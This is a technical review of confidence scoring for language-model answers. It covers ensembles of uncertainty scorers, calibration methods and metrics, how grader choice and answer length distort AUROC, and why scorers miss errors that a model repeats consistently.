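With m samples plus the original answer, n is m + 1, as in Bouchard and Chauhan's formula. The software's tutorial, CVS Health's *Tunable Ensemble for LLM Uncertainty (Advanced)*, shows log m instead of log(m + 1). If the original answer and five samples all had different meanings, the tutorial's version would give 1 − log 6 / log 5, or about −0.11, which is below 0.

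The normalized score also depends on how many answers the system draws. If the answers split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is log 2 no matter how many the system draws. But the score is 0.61 with six answers and 0.75 with sixteen, although the model is no more certain in the second case.

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A rescaled score of 0.6 then means an average similarity of only 0.2, whereas an exact match rate of 0.6 means that three in five samples repeated the answer word for word, so using the same threshold for both would make little sense.

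Rescaling can't make a scorer better at ranking answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing conversion leaves it unchanged (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*).

### Averaging several scorers

Once scores share a range, software can average them. UQLM, a free package from CVS Health, can combine several types of scorer. The table summarises the types that Bouchard and Chauhan's software page listed in November 2026.

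| Family | Example | Extra generations | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Non-contradiction probability | Several | No |
| White-box, one answer | Minimum token probability | None | Yes |
| White-box, several answers | Semantic entropy from token probabilities | Several | Yes |
| Self-reflection | P(True) | One | Yes |
| LLM judges | A panel of three models | One per judge | No |
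| Long-text | Claims compared with samples | Several | No |
| Code | Share of sampled programs that appear to do the same thing | Depends on the scorer | Depends on the scorer |

The code scorers assess programs without running them. In the table's example, a language model judges whether two programs would produce the same outputs, so the result is a confidence score rather than an output-level check.

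An ensemble is a weighted average of K scores:

ŝ(y) = w₁ŝ₁(y) + w₂ŝ₂(y) + … + w_K ŝ_K(y)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. UQLM's default ensemble needs no graded answers because it uses fixed weights from an earlier method: 0.56 for non-contradiction, 0.14 for exact match and 0.30 for the model's own verdict on its answer. In the earlier example about Gustav Holst's birth, the first two scores were 0.74 and 0.50. If the model's verdict is "uncertain", which counts as 0.5, the ensemble score is 0.56 × 0.74 + 0.14 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50, or about 0.63.

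With graded answers, the software can search for better weights. It can look for the weights that give the highest AUROC and then choose a threshold separately, or it can choose the weights and the threshold together to give the highest F1. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that the system accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

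AUROC seems the better target if the threshold may change later, because F1 applies to only one threshold.

CVS Health's tutorial tunes an ensemble of five scorers on 50 graded school mathematics problems. By default, the software tries 100 sets of weights. The chosen weights were 0.52 for non-contradiction, 0.18 for token probability, 0.15 for exact match, and 0.09 and 0.06 for the two LLM judges. The threshold with the highest F1 score was 0.36.

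The tutorial then applies the ensemble to 49 other problems, of which the model got 28 right. The ensemble's precision and recall imply that it accepted 41 answers, 27 of them right, for an F1 of 0.78. Accepting every answer would have given 0.73, and the tuned ensemble let through 14 of the 21 wrong answers. F1 in this form does not directly reward rejecting a wrong answer, so it can favour a lenient threshold. A developer who mainly wants to stop errors would do better to tune for a different metric.

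### How much an ensemble helps

Bouchard and Chauhan tested tuned ensembles on 24 combinations of six question sets and four models. In their 2025 NeurIPS workshop results, the ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best individual scorer in 18 combinations and a higher F1 in 16. The NLI-based scorers were less effective when a model's sampled answers varied little. In the abstract of the final journal version, also from 2025, they write that the ensemble "typically surpasses its individual components", which fits the workshop counts.

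An early draft from April 2025, still in circulation, has figures for only two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. For Gemini's answers, the ensemble's F1 was clearly ahead of the best individual scorer's on one set of questions (0.62 compared with 0.58), level on two and slightly behind on three. An ensemble can fall behind because the weights that work best on the tuning answers may not be the best for new ones. LLM judges did very poorly in the draft, with an AUROC of 0.51 on one set of arithmetic problems, compared with 0.88 for normalized semantic negentropy. Bouchard and Chauhan note there that newer judges may do better, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

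Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested ensembles more widely, on short answers, long answers and computer programs from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 2.5 models. They compared the weighted average with three other ways of combining scores. Logistic regression also gives each score a weight, but then passes the total through the same S-shaped function as a linear probe. Random forests and gradient boosting build many small decision trees, so the effect of one score can depend on the value of another.

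The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best individual scorer in 30 of 32 combinations of model and question set. Most of the gains were modest, such as 0.01 to 0.02 for programs, but they were about 0.06 and 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of mathematics problems. Chauhan and colleagues call the comparison conservative because they chose the best individual scorer using the test answers. But the ensemble's figure is also the best of four methods, so both figures were raised by choosing after the results were known.

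Combining scorers helps most when they use different evidence. Ensembles of black-box scorers beat the best individual black-box scorer in 19 of 20 combinations for short answers. Ensembles that used only the token probabilities of a single answer beat the best individual scorer of that type in 11 of 20, probably because all the scores come from the same few numbers. A developer who can generate only one answer per question therefore has little reason to build an ensemble of token-probability scores.

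### Measuring calibration

The calibration errors in earlier sections are mostly expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between score and accuracy across bands of answers. If band b has n_b of the n graded answers, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in b − average score in b|

The Brier score needs no bands. For scores s and grades a of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), it is

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (s − a)²

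Suppose a scorer gives only three different scores, and a developer grades a first batch of 100 answers. The simplest correction replaces each raw score with the share of first-batch answers with that score that were right. The developer then grades a second batch to test the correction.

| Raw score | Right in first batch | Calibrated score | Right in second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 35 of 50 | 0.70 | 33 of 50 |
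| 0.80 | 12 of 30 | 0.40 | 15 of 30 |
| 0.60 | 4 of 20 | 0.20 | 4 of 20 |

In the second batch, the raw scores differ from the share of right answers by 0.29, 0.30 and 0.40. Weighting these gaps by the number of answers gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.315. The same calculation gives 0.05 for the calibrated scores. The next table also includes a scorer that gives every answer a score of 0.51, the share of right answers in the first batch.

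| Score used on the second batch | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.68 |
| Calibrated | 0.050 | 0.223 | 0.68 |
| 0.51 for every answer | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Calibration greatly reduced ECE and left AUROC unchanged. The constant score has the lowest ECE, much like Scorer B in the first section. The Brier score penalises it for treating all answers alike, which is one reason to report both ECE and the Brier score. ECE also depends on where the researcher sets the band boundaries, which is partly why Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score as one of their main measures.

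### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to graded answers. It first turns the score into log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), then stretches and shifts the result and converts it back:

g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in a linear probe. The software sets a and b to minimise the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual grades. For the first batch above, a = 0.85 and b = −1.65 fit well and turn raw scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 into about 0.70, 0.38 and 0.21. Temperature scaling is a simpler version with only one number to fit, g(s) = σ(logit(s)/T). A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so it could not have corrected the 0.80 in this example, which should be 0.40.

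Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the curve except that a higher raw score can't get a lower calibrated score. If the shares of right answers already rise with the raw score, as in the first batch, it uses those shares as the calibrated scores. If they don't, it merges neighbouring groups. Suppose only 3 of the 30 answers scored 0.80 had been right, compared with 4 of the 20 scored 0.60. Isotonic regression would pool these 50 answers and give each a score of 7/50, or 0.14. Merging creates ties, so isotonic regression, unlike Platt scaling, can change AUROC slightly.

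CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo* applies isotonic regression to the geometric mean of token probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,500 factual questions, and a smaller Gemini model graded the answers against an answer key. The demo fits the regression on 1,000 of these answers and tests it on the other 500.

| | Average score | Share right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
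| Before calibration | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.428 | 0.421 |
| After calibration | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.031 | 0.233 |

The raw scores were almost useless as probabilities, and calibration removed most of the error. But giving all 500 answers a score of 0.48 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.250, so the calibrated scores are only slightly more informative than using the average for every answer. One answer with a raw score of 0.98 received a calibrated score of 0.63, which reflects the uncertainty better but doesn't help much in deciding whether to release the answer. The gap in the worst band barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.50, perhaps because few answers fell into that band.

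### Learning the probability from scores and past questions

A classifier trained on graded answers can combine and calibrate scores in one step. In Chauhan and colleagues' experiments, the best ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) never exceeded 0.06, although individual scorers were often poorly calibrated.

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, also use the model's record on similar questions. They divide the graded answers into a training set and a reference set. For each new question, they compare embeddings to find the 20 most similar questions in the reference set. A classifier, either a logistic regression or a random forest, receives the grades of those 20 answers, how similar each question is to the new one, and the averages and standard deviations of both. It also receives scores based on the model's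 answers to the new question, such as semantic entropy. The classifier then outputs an estimated probability that the answer is right.

Suppose a chatbot answers two new questions, one about a capital city and one about a minor football transfer. It previously answered 18 of the 20 questions most similar to the first correctly, but only 5 of the 20 most similar to the second. Even if the two answers have the same semantic entropy, the classifier can give the one about the capital a higher score. Of the scorers in earlier sections, only trained ones have access to this kind of evidence.

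The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. "Agreement" is the best score from several methods that compare 20 sampled answers. The temperature-scaled column shows the results for the model's stated confidence after the simplest correction.

| Question set | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, classifier | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, temperature-scaled | ECE, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
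| Common sense | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Google searches | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| School science | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

Across three sizes of GPT-4.1, the classifier had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, by margins of 0.013 to 0.074. For calibration, it was often no better than temperature scaling. Its large advantage was on SimpleQA, where temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.183.

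A reference set of past questions doesn't replace agreement among repeated answers. When Mbacke and colleagues removed the agreement scores and kept only stated confidence and the reference set, AUROC for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA fell from 0.782 to 0.667, below the 0.769 for agreement alone. SimpleQA covers many unrelated facts, so a model's success on one question may be weak evidence about the next. The method should be more useful for a customer service system that gets similar questions every day, but this is a guess because the experiments used general question sets.

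### How many graded answers are needed

The number depends on how much the software has to learn. Temperature scaling fits one parameter, Platt scaling fits two, and a random forest may fit thousands of branches.

| Task | Graded answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling in a new subject | 16 | Did harm less often than a correction from another subject, in Afrin and Shihab's tests |
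| Isotonic regression for mathematics | 50 | Often effective, in tests by Ma, Schell and colleagues |
| Weighted average or logistic regression | 100–200 | Often reached its best AUROC, in Chauhan and colleagues' tests |
| Random forest or gradient boosting | 300–500 | Needed this many to level off in the same tests |

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), the source of the second row, tested five open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that the number needed varied with the difficulty of the questions. CVS Health, by contrast, recommends Platt scaling for small sets of graded answers and isotonic regression for larger ones. The usual argument is that a flexible curve can fit random variation in a small sample. With 50 answers, a developer could fit both and compare them on answers not used for fitting.

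Mbacke and colleagues used sets of 4,326 to 10,000 questions, so their results don't show whether a reference set of a few hundred would work.

Checking calibration can take more answers than fitting it. If answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time, the share of right answers in a band of 20 will typically be off by about 10 percentage points by chance, and in a band of 200 by about 3. A test with 100 answers in ten bands can therefore show a sizeable expected calibration error (ECE) for a perfectly calibrated scorer.

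The answers also need grading, though a language model with an answer key can grade short ones well. Chauhan and colleagues had two people check 400 grades from Gemini 2.5 Flash. One agreed with 98.8% of the grades and the other with 96.2%, and they agreed with each other on 97.5%.

### What breaks calibration

A score is calibrated on answers the developer graded, so it can become wrong if the questions change, even if the model and the scorer stay the same.

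The simplest case is a change in the base rate, the overall share of right answers. Suppose 60% of a system's answers are right, and answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The odds of being right are 1.5 for an average answer and 4 for one with this score, so the score multiplies the odds by about 2.67. Then the questions get harder, and only 30% of answers are right, which gives odds of 0.43. If right and wrong answers each keep the same spread of scores as before, an answer scored 0.8 now has odds of 0.43 × 2.67, or about 1.14, so it is right only 53% of the time. AUROC has not changed, so a developer who monitors only AUROC would miss the problem.

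A change of task can also alter the relationship between scores and correctness. Afrin and Shihab tested this with 13 LLM judges, mostly small open-weight models, which stated the probability that an answer was correct. The answers came from two very small models and covered eight tasks, including mathematics, summaries and programs. They fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, in 1,176 transfers. In the main group of 448, the raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414 on the new task, worse than the 0.250 from stating 0.5 for every answer.

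A Platt correction fitted on the old task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 graded answers from the new task. Some of this difference may be due to the different methods or to the old-task correction being fitted on only 24 answers. Still, a few graded answers from the new task appear to be more useful than a correction fitted on another task.

A drop in accuracy is not a reliable warning that a correction will fail. Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in accuracy between two tasks was only weakly related to how badly a correction failed, with a correlation of 0.25 for answers from one model and 0.09 for the other. Two tasks can have the same accuracy but very different calibration. As an extreme example, suppose accuracy is 50% on each of two new tasks, and on both, half of the answers score 0.25 and the other half score 0.75. On one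 task, 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are right, so calibration is perfect. On the other task, the shares are reversed, so every score is off by 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task from ungraded examples alone. For example, if the questions and scores look the same whether 25% or 75% of the answers are right, the best compromise is a score of 0.5, which is off by 0.25 in either case.

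A correction can make scores worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested methods that learn to predict how often a model's answers will agree. A version based on token probabilities had a low ECE on familiar questions, but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when it was trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. The paper suggests that the relationship between token probability and agreement differs between sets.

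Sometimes ranking fails as well, and then recalibration can't help. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that AUROC fell to about 0.5 on biomedical questions that were much harder than the ones used for calibration. Recalibrating those scores could at best produce something like the constant 0.51 in the earlier table. Ranking transfers much more reliably between related tasks. When Chauhan and colleagues trained an ensemble on one set of questions and used it on another in the same field, AUROC fell by at most 0.03, and the ensemble still beat the best individual scorer in 23 of 28 cases.

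Rewording the prompt can shift confidence scores even when the questions stay the same. Stated confidence changed when Meyer and colleagues reworded their request, so a calibration curve fitted to scores from the old wording would be applied to different scores under the new one.

A new model version can change both accuracy and scores. *DiCal* (2026) traces the overconfidence that comes with post-training to changes in a model's final token probabilities and in the processing that leads to them. An update can also leave calibrated scores too low. If answers with a raw score of 0.95 used to be right 70% of the time and a better version gets 85% of them right, the old curve still gives them 0.70, and good answers are sent to review unnecessarily. Ma, Schell and colleagues found that calibration curves often transferred well from one model or question set to another but not in the reverse direction,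 so it is hard to predict whether an old curve will still work after an update. Chauhan and colleagues did not test their ensembles on answers from a new model. Until someone has graded a sample of the new version's answers, it is safer to treat its scores as uncalibrated.

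## How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones

To test a scorer, researchers give a model questions with known answers. The scorer gives each of the model's answers a confidence score, a grader compares each one with the known answer and labels it right or wrong, and the researchers calculate AUROC from the scores and labels. AUROC values between 0.7 and 0.9 are common on trivia questions, but they depend on more than the scorer.

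### The grader

People can't grade tens of thousands of answers for every experiment, so researchers usually leave the grading to software. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, point out that the published figure is therefore only an estimate of the true AUROC. In terms of confidence scores, it is

measured AUROC = P(ŝ(yᵢ) > ŝ(yⱼ) | g(yᵢ) = right, g(yⱼ) = wrong)

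where g is the grader's label, which may differ from the true one.

Many papers have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap developed for judging summaries, to grade answers. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is that series' share of the answer, recall is its share of the reference, and F1 combines the two. If the reference is "1874" and the model answers "Gustav Holst was born in 1874", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/6, so F1 is 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.3, the grader marks this correct answer wrong. "He was born in 1874" has an F1 of 0.33, so it passes at 0.3 but fails at 0.5, another common cut-off. The wrong answer "Printers Guild of Great Britain" scores 0.8 against the reference "Production Guild of Great Britain" and passes at both cut-offs.

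Other graders compare embeddings or ask a language model whether the answer matches the reference. Liang and colleagues note that papers often don't state how they define correctness, even though readers compare the results as if every paper used the same definition.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much the choice of grader matters by labelling the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the AUROC of two of the six scorers on two of the three question sets.

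| Model and scorer | Google searches, ROUGE → judge | Trivia, ROUGE → judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.843 → 0.627 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.726 → 0.707 |
| Llama, perplexity | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.733 → 0.789 |
| Llama, semantic entropy | 0.778 → 0.742 | 0.769 → 0.832 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, comes from dividing the loss of 0.268 in the first cell by the lower score. As a share of the starting score, the drop is 31%, still the largest of 36 comparisons. Choosing ROUGE made perplexity look like an excellent scorer for Mistral when it was a poor one, but it did not inflate every result. With Llama, the averages for perplexity and semantic entropy over the three question sets barely changed.

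Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with about 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. Each grader had flagged 96% of the real hallucinations. The sample deliberately included many answers that the two graders had labelled differently, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

### How answer length inflates a result

A grader that makes random mistakes does limited harm. If half the answers are right and the grader mislabels a random 10% of all answers, a scorer with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.82, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.66. Both measurements are too low, but the better scorer still ranks higher.

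Grading mistakes do much more harm when they depend on something that also affects the score. Take 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with 30 right answers in each group. A scorer looks only at length and gives every short answer 0.8 and every long one 0.3. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so the scorer's true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader labels the short answers correctly but marks every long answer wrong because of the extra words. It then labels 30 answers right, all short, and 70 wrong, 20 short and 50 long. Each answer labeled right scores higher than 50 of the 70 labeled wrong and ties with the other 20. Ties count as half, so the measured AUROC is (50 + 10)/70, or 0.86.

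Sequence probability has this weakness because it falls with every extra token. Santilli and colleagues prove that any such shared bias distorts the comparison of scorers, and they looked for it in tests of eight scorers with seven graders, four models and four question sets. Scoring answers by length alone was competitive when the grader used word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when the grader was a language model. Four people graded each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them most closely.

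*The Illusion of Progress* raised AUROC without improving any answer. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times increased the AUROC measured with ROUGE on the Google questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length can also be a real sign of error. Even when the judge labeled the answers in that study, the wrong ones tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that starts with a mistake goes on to elaborate it. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral and 0.72 for Llama, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 for semantic entropy. Length did better than perplexity for Mistral and clearly worse for Llama. The length of the single released answer was less informative, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.67. A paper that proposes a new scorer should report these simple baselines, because a scorer that beats them by only 0.02 may not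 justify much extra computation.

A language model is a safer grader than ROUGE, but it too can share biases with the method that scores confidence. If the same model grades the answers and states the confidence, it may be confident in its own misconceptions and also mark them right, which would make the confidence scores look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than they are. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any automatic grader against human labels before using it on a new task.

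### Errors that a model repeats

Even with accurate labels, an average AUROC can hide a group of errors that the scorer almost never catches. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model gives every time. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

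This definition is strict, since even a wrong answer with a 90% chance of appearing in each sample would appear in all 15 only about one time in five. Most self-consistent errors are therefore answers to which the model gives nearly all its probability, at least at this fairly low temperature.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

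To measure how well scorers detect each kind of error, the researchers built two test sets with the same right answers and equal numbers of wrong ones. The wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one set and all self-consistent errors in the other. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on the SciQ science questions.

| Scorer | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
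| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three methods that need no training, but on self-consistent errors it did slightly worse than guessing, scoring between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two question sets.

Much of this fall to a near-random AUROC follows from how the researchers chose the errors. An error whose samples all agree has zero entropy, the most confident score possible. A right answer can at best tie with it, and scores as less confident if its own samples vary at all. If 10% of right answers show some variation, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. A few results are slightly above 0.5 because the experiment drew fresh samples for semantic entropy. The more informative results are therefore the number of such errors and the declines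 of the other scorers, which do not measure agreement directly.

The number matters because AUROC averages over all the wrong answers. If q is the share of errors that are self-consistent, semantic entropy's overall AUROC in this example is

AUROC = (1 − q) × 0.88 + q × 0.46

Suppose a small model makes 100 errors, 20 of them self-consistent, and its overall AUROC is 0.80. If a larger model makes 40 errors, 20 of them self-consistent, its AUROC is 0.67, although it is wrong less than half as often. A system with a lower AUROC can therefore be safer, but its remaining errors are harder to find.

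Probes lost less because they learn from graded answers, including examples of self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on trivia and tested it on SciQ, its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73. They don't know what causes these errors but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

### Adding a second model

Different models often have different blind spots. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same errors consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. The combined error score is

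score = (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

where s₁ and s₂ come from the probes on the first and second models, and the researchers choose λ, between 0 and 1, using separate graded answers. The second model only has to read the answer once, so this takes much less computation than sampling ten answers from each of two models.

Adding the second model improved detection of self-consistent errors in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.01 to 0.08 in AUROC when the researchers trained the probes on the same question set.

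It is less clear how much of the gain comes from combining two models. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the first probe alone scored 0.825. Adding Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, raised this to 0.845. Adding Qwen2.5-72B instead gave 0.869, but the best λ was 1, which means the system ignored the first model. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best λ was 0.85 and the result was 0.879, compared with 0.874 for the second model alone. A large second model seems to help mainly because it knows more, so it would be of little use to someone who already runs the strongest model available.

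The 9.6% overlap may also understate how often both models are wrong, because it leaves out questions that the second model got wrong in some other way or only some of the time. The models in Sánchez's tests, for instance, tended to fail the same tasks.

### What reasoning does to repeated errors

Tan and colleagues tested models that answer without reasoning first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with themselves by switching their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. Each model answered every problem eight times. For each problem with n wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, drawn at random, are the same:

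C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where nₐ is the number of times wrong answer a appears. If five wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons of model and question set. For the 32-billion-parameter model, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions. C still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data when Althoubi used only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, so the increase isn't just a side effect of reasoning leaving only the hardest problems wrong.

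Reasoning also made the models much more accurate, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average. Fewer errors got through, but in those that remained, the samples were more likely to agree on the wrong answer. Reasoning can also change what token probabilities indicate. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. A developer who turns reasoning on should therefore retest a token-probability scorer before relying on it.

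Althoubi also describes a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. This figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from students' separate runs for a graduate course, and nobody recorded which version of the model each run used. Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. Shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

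Combining two kinds of score may not catch these errors either. Huang and colleagues looked only at post-trained models' answers that had a token-probability score of at least 0.95. Among these, agreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. A system that has already rejected answers with low token probabilities would therefore gain almost nothing by also checking whether repeated answers agree. The entropy of the model's final token probabilities was somewhat better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

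### Do scorers detect consistency or correctness?

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue that detectors detect consistency, not correctness. They define consistency by changing the prompt instead of resampling. For example, they shuffle the answer options or the worked examples and count how often the model's choice stays the same. Llama 2 13B Chat was right on about 35% of the questions in Med-HALT, a medical test, whichever version of the prompt they used, but its choice changed with the prompt on about 60% of the questions.

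Errors on TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, mostly persisted across prompts, while many errors on Med-HALT did not. A scorer that measures uncertainty therefore has a much better chance of separating right answers from wrong ones on tests like Med-HALT.

Ganesh and colleagues then applied four detectors, including perplexity and a version of SelfCheckGPT, to answers from 16 models on three question sets. For each of the 12 combinations of detector and question set, they tested whether the average detection score differed between right and wrong answers, and between consistent and inconsistent ones. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in 11 of the 12 tests for consistency and 6 of the 12 for correctness. On TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors' average scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

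These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper. The detectors follow consistency more reliably than correctness, but they carry some information about correctness on the other two question sets. The researchers acknowledge that a significance test on averages doesn't measure how well a score ranks individual answers. The models are fairly old (the newest is Llama 3 8B), and all the questions are multiple choice.

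*Position*, an ICML 2026 paper, makes the argument more broadly. It describes most current methods as clustering algorithms that measure how consistent a model's outputs are with each other, and warns that they can create a false sense of safety. But consistency is useful evidence wherever right answers are more consistent than wrong ones, and AUROCs of 0.8 on trivia show that they often are.

The relationship can even reverse across models. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for benchmark performance. Someone choosing between two medical models therefore can't assume that the more consistent one is more reliable.

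### Questions with several good answers

Most tests use questions with a single correct answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied questions with several correct answers, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Good answers include metformin and sulfonylureas, though some are more common choices than others.

Let p be the model's probabilities for the possible answers and p* the true ones. Tomov and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

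KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(a) log(p*(a) / p(a))

The error is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. If only one answer is correct, the formula reduces to −log p(correct answer). High entropy then guarantees a large error, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't have assigned much to the correct answer. Low entropy usually means a small error, as long as the model is rarely confident and wrong.

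When a question has several good answers, neither connection holds. Suppose a model spreads its probability over K answers. If the true probabilities are the same as the model's, the error is zero. But if the only correct answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/K, so the error is at least log K. The model's outputs are identical in both cases, so no score based only on those outputs can distinguish them.

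To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true probability of each answer to two sets of ambiguous questions from how often the answer appears in Wikipedia with the question's key terms. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they estimated 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. They measured how well each scorer ranked questions by the size of the model's error, using a statistic that works like AUROC. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on trivia but 0.55 and 0.66 on the ambiguous sets. Other agreement scorers, probes and a combination of three different models also did poorly on the ambiguous sets.

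This is a stricter test than separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but it has a very large error by this measure because it gives no probability to "Anna". A user who needs one valid answer would not care about that error. The results therefore leave open whether scores can separate good answers from bad ones on ambiguous questions, but they show that disagreement is no longer a reliable sign of missing knowledge on such questions. A threshold chosen on trivia could thus reject many good answers to more open questions.

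### Tests with known probabilities

Estimates from Wikipedia are a rough substitute for true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using small invented worlds whose rules fix the exact probability of each outcome. In one world, a model reads a short memo about a research paper and states the probability that the paper will be accepted. The memo describes qualities such as novelty and clarity, which the simulation turns into a score. The simulation then adds a random adjustment that isn't in the memo, and accepts the paper if the total is at least 11.5 and the paper has no serious flaw in validity.

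If a paper without such a flaw scores 12, it is rejected only when the adjustment is −1 or lower. That happens 14% of the time, so the true probability of acceptance is 0.86. A forecast of 0.86 is correct even if this paper is rejected. With real data, a researcher would see only the rejection and would have to group the forecast with many others to judge whether it was good.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models in three worlds, which concern peer review, loan defaults, and an AI system that may be leaking a secret. They gave the models 25 example memos with their outcomes and measured the KL divergence between the stated and true probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. As the number of example memos rose from zero to 50, GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence on peer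 review rose from 0.199 to 0.411. For comparison, stating 0.5 when the truth is 0.86 gives a divergence of 0.29.

The invented worlds also confirm that perfectly calibrated scores can show a calibration error by chance. When Dai and colleagues estimated the error across many subgroups of memos, it was above zero even for the true probabilities at every sample size they tried.

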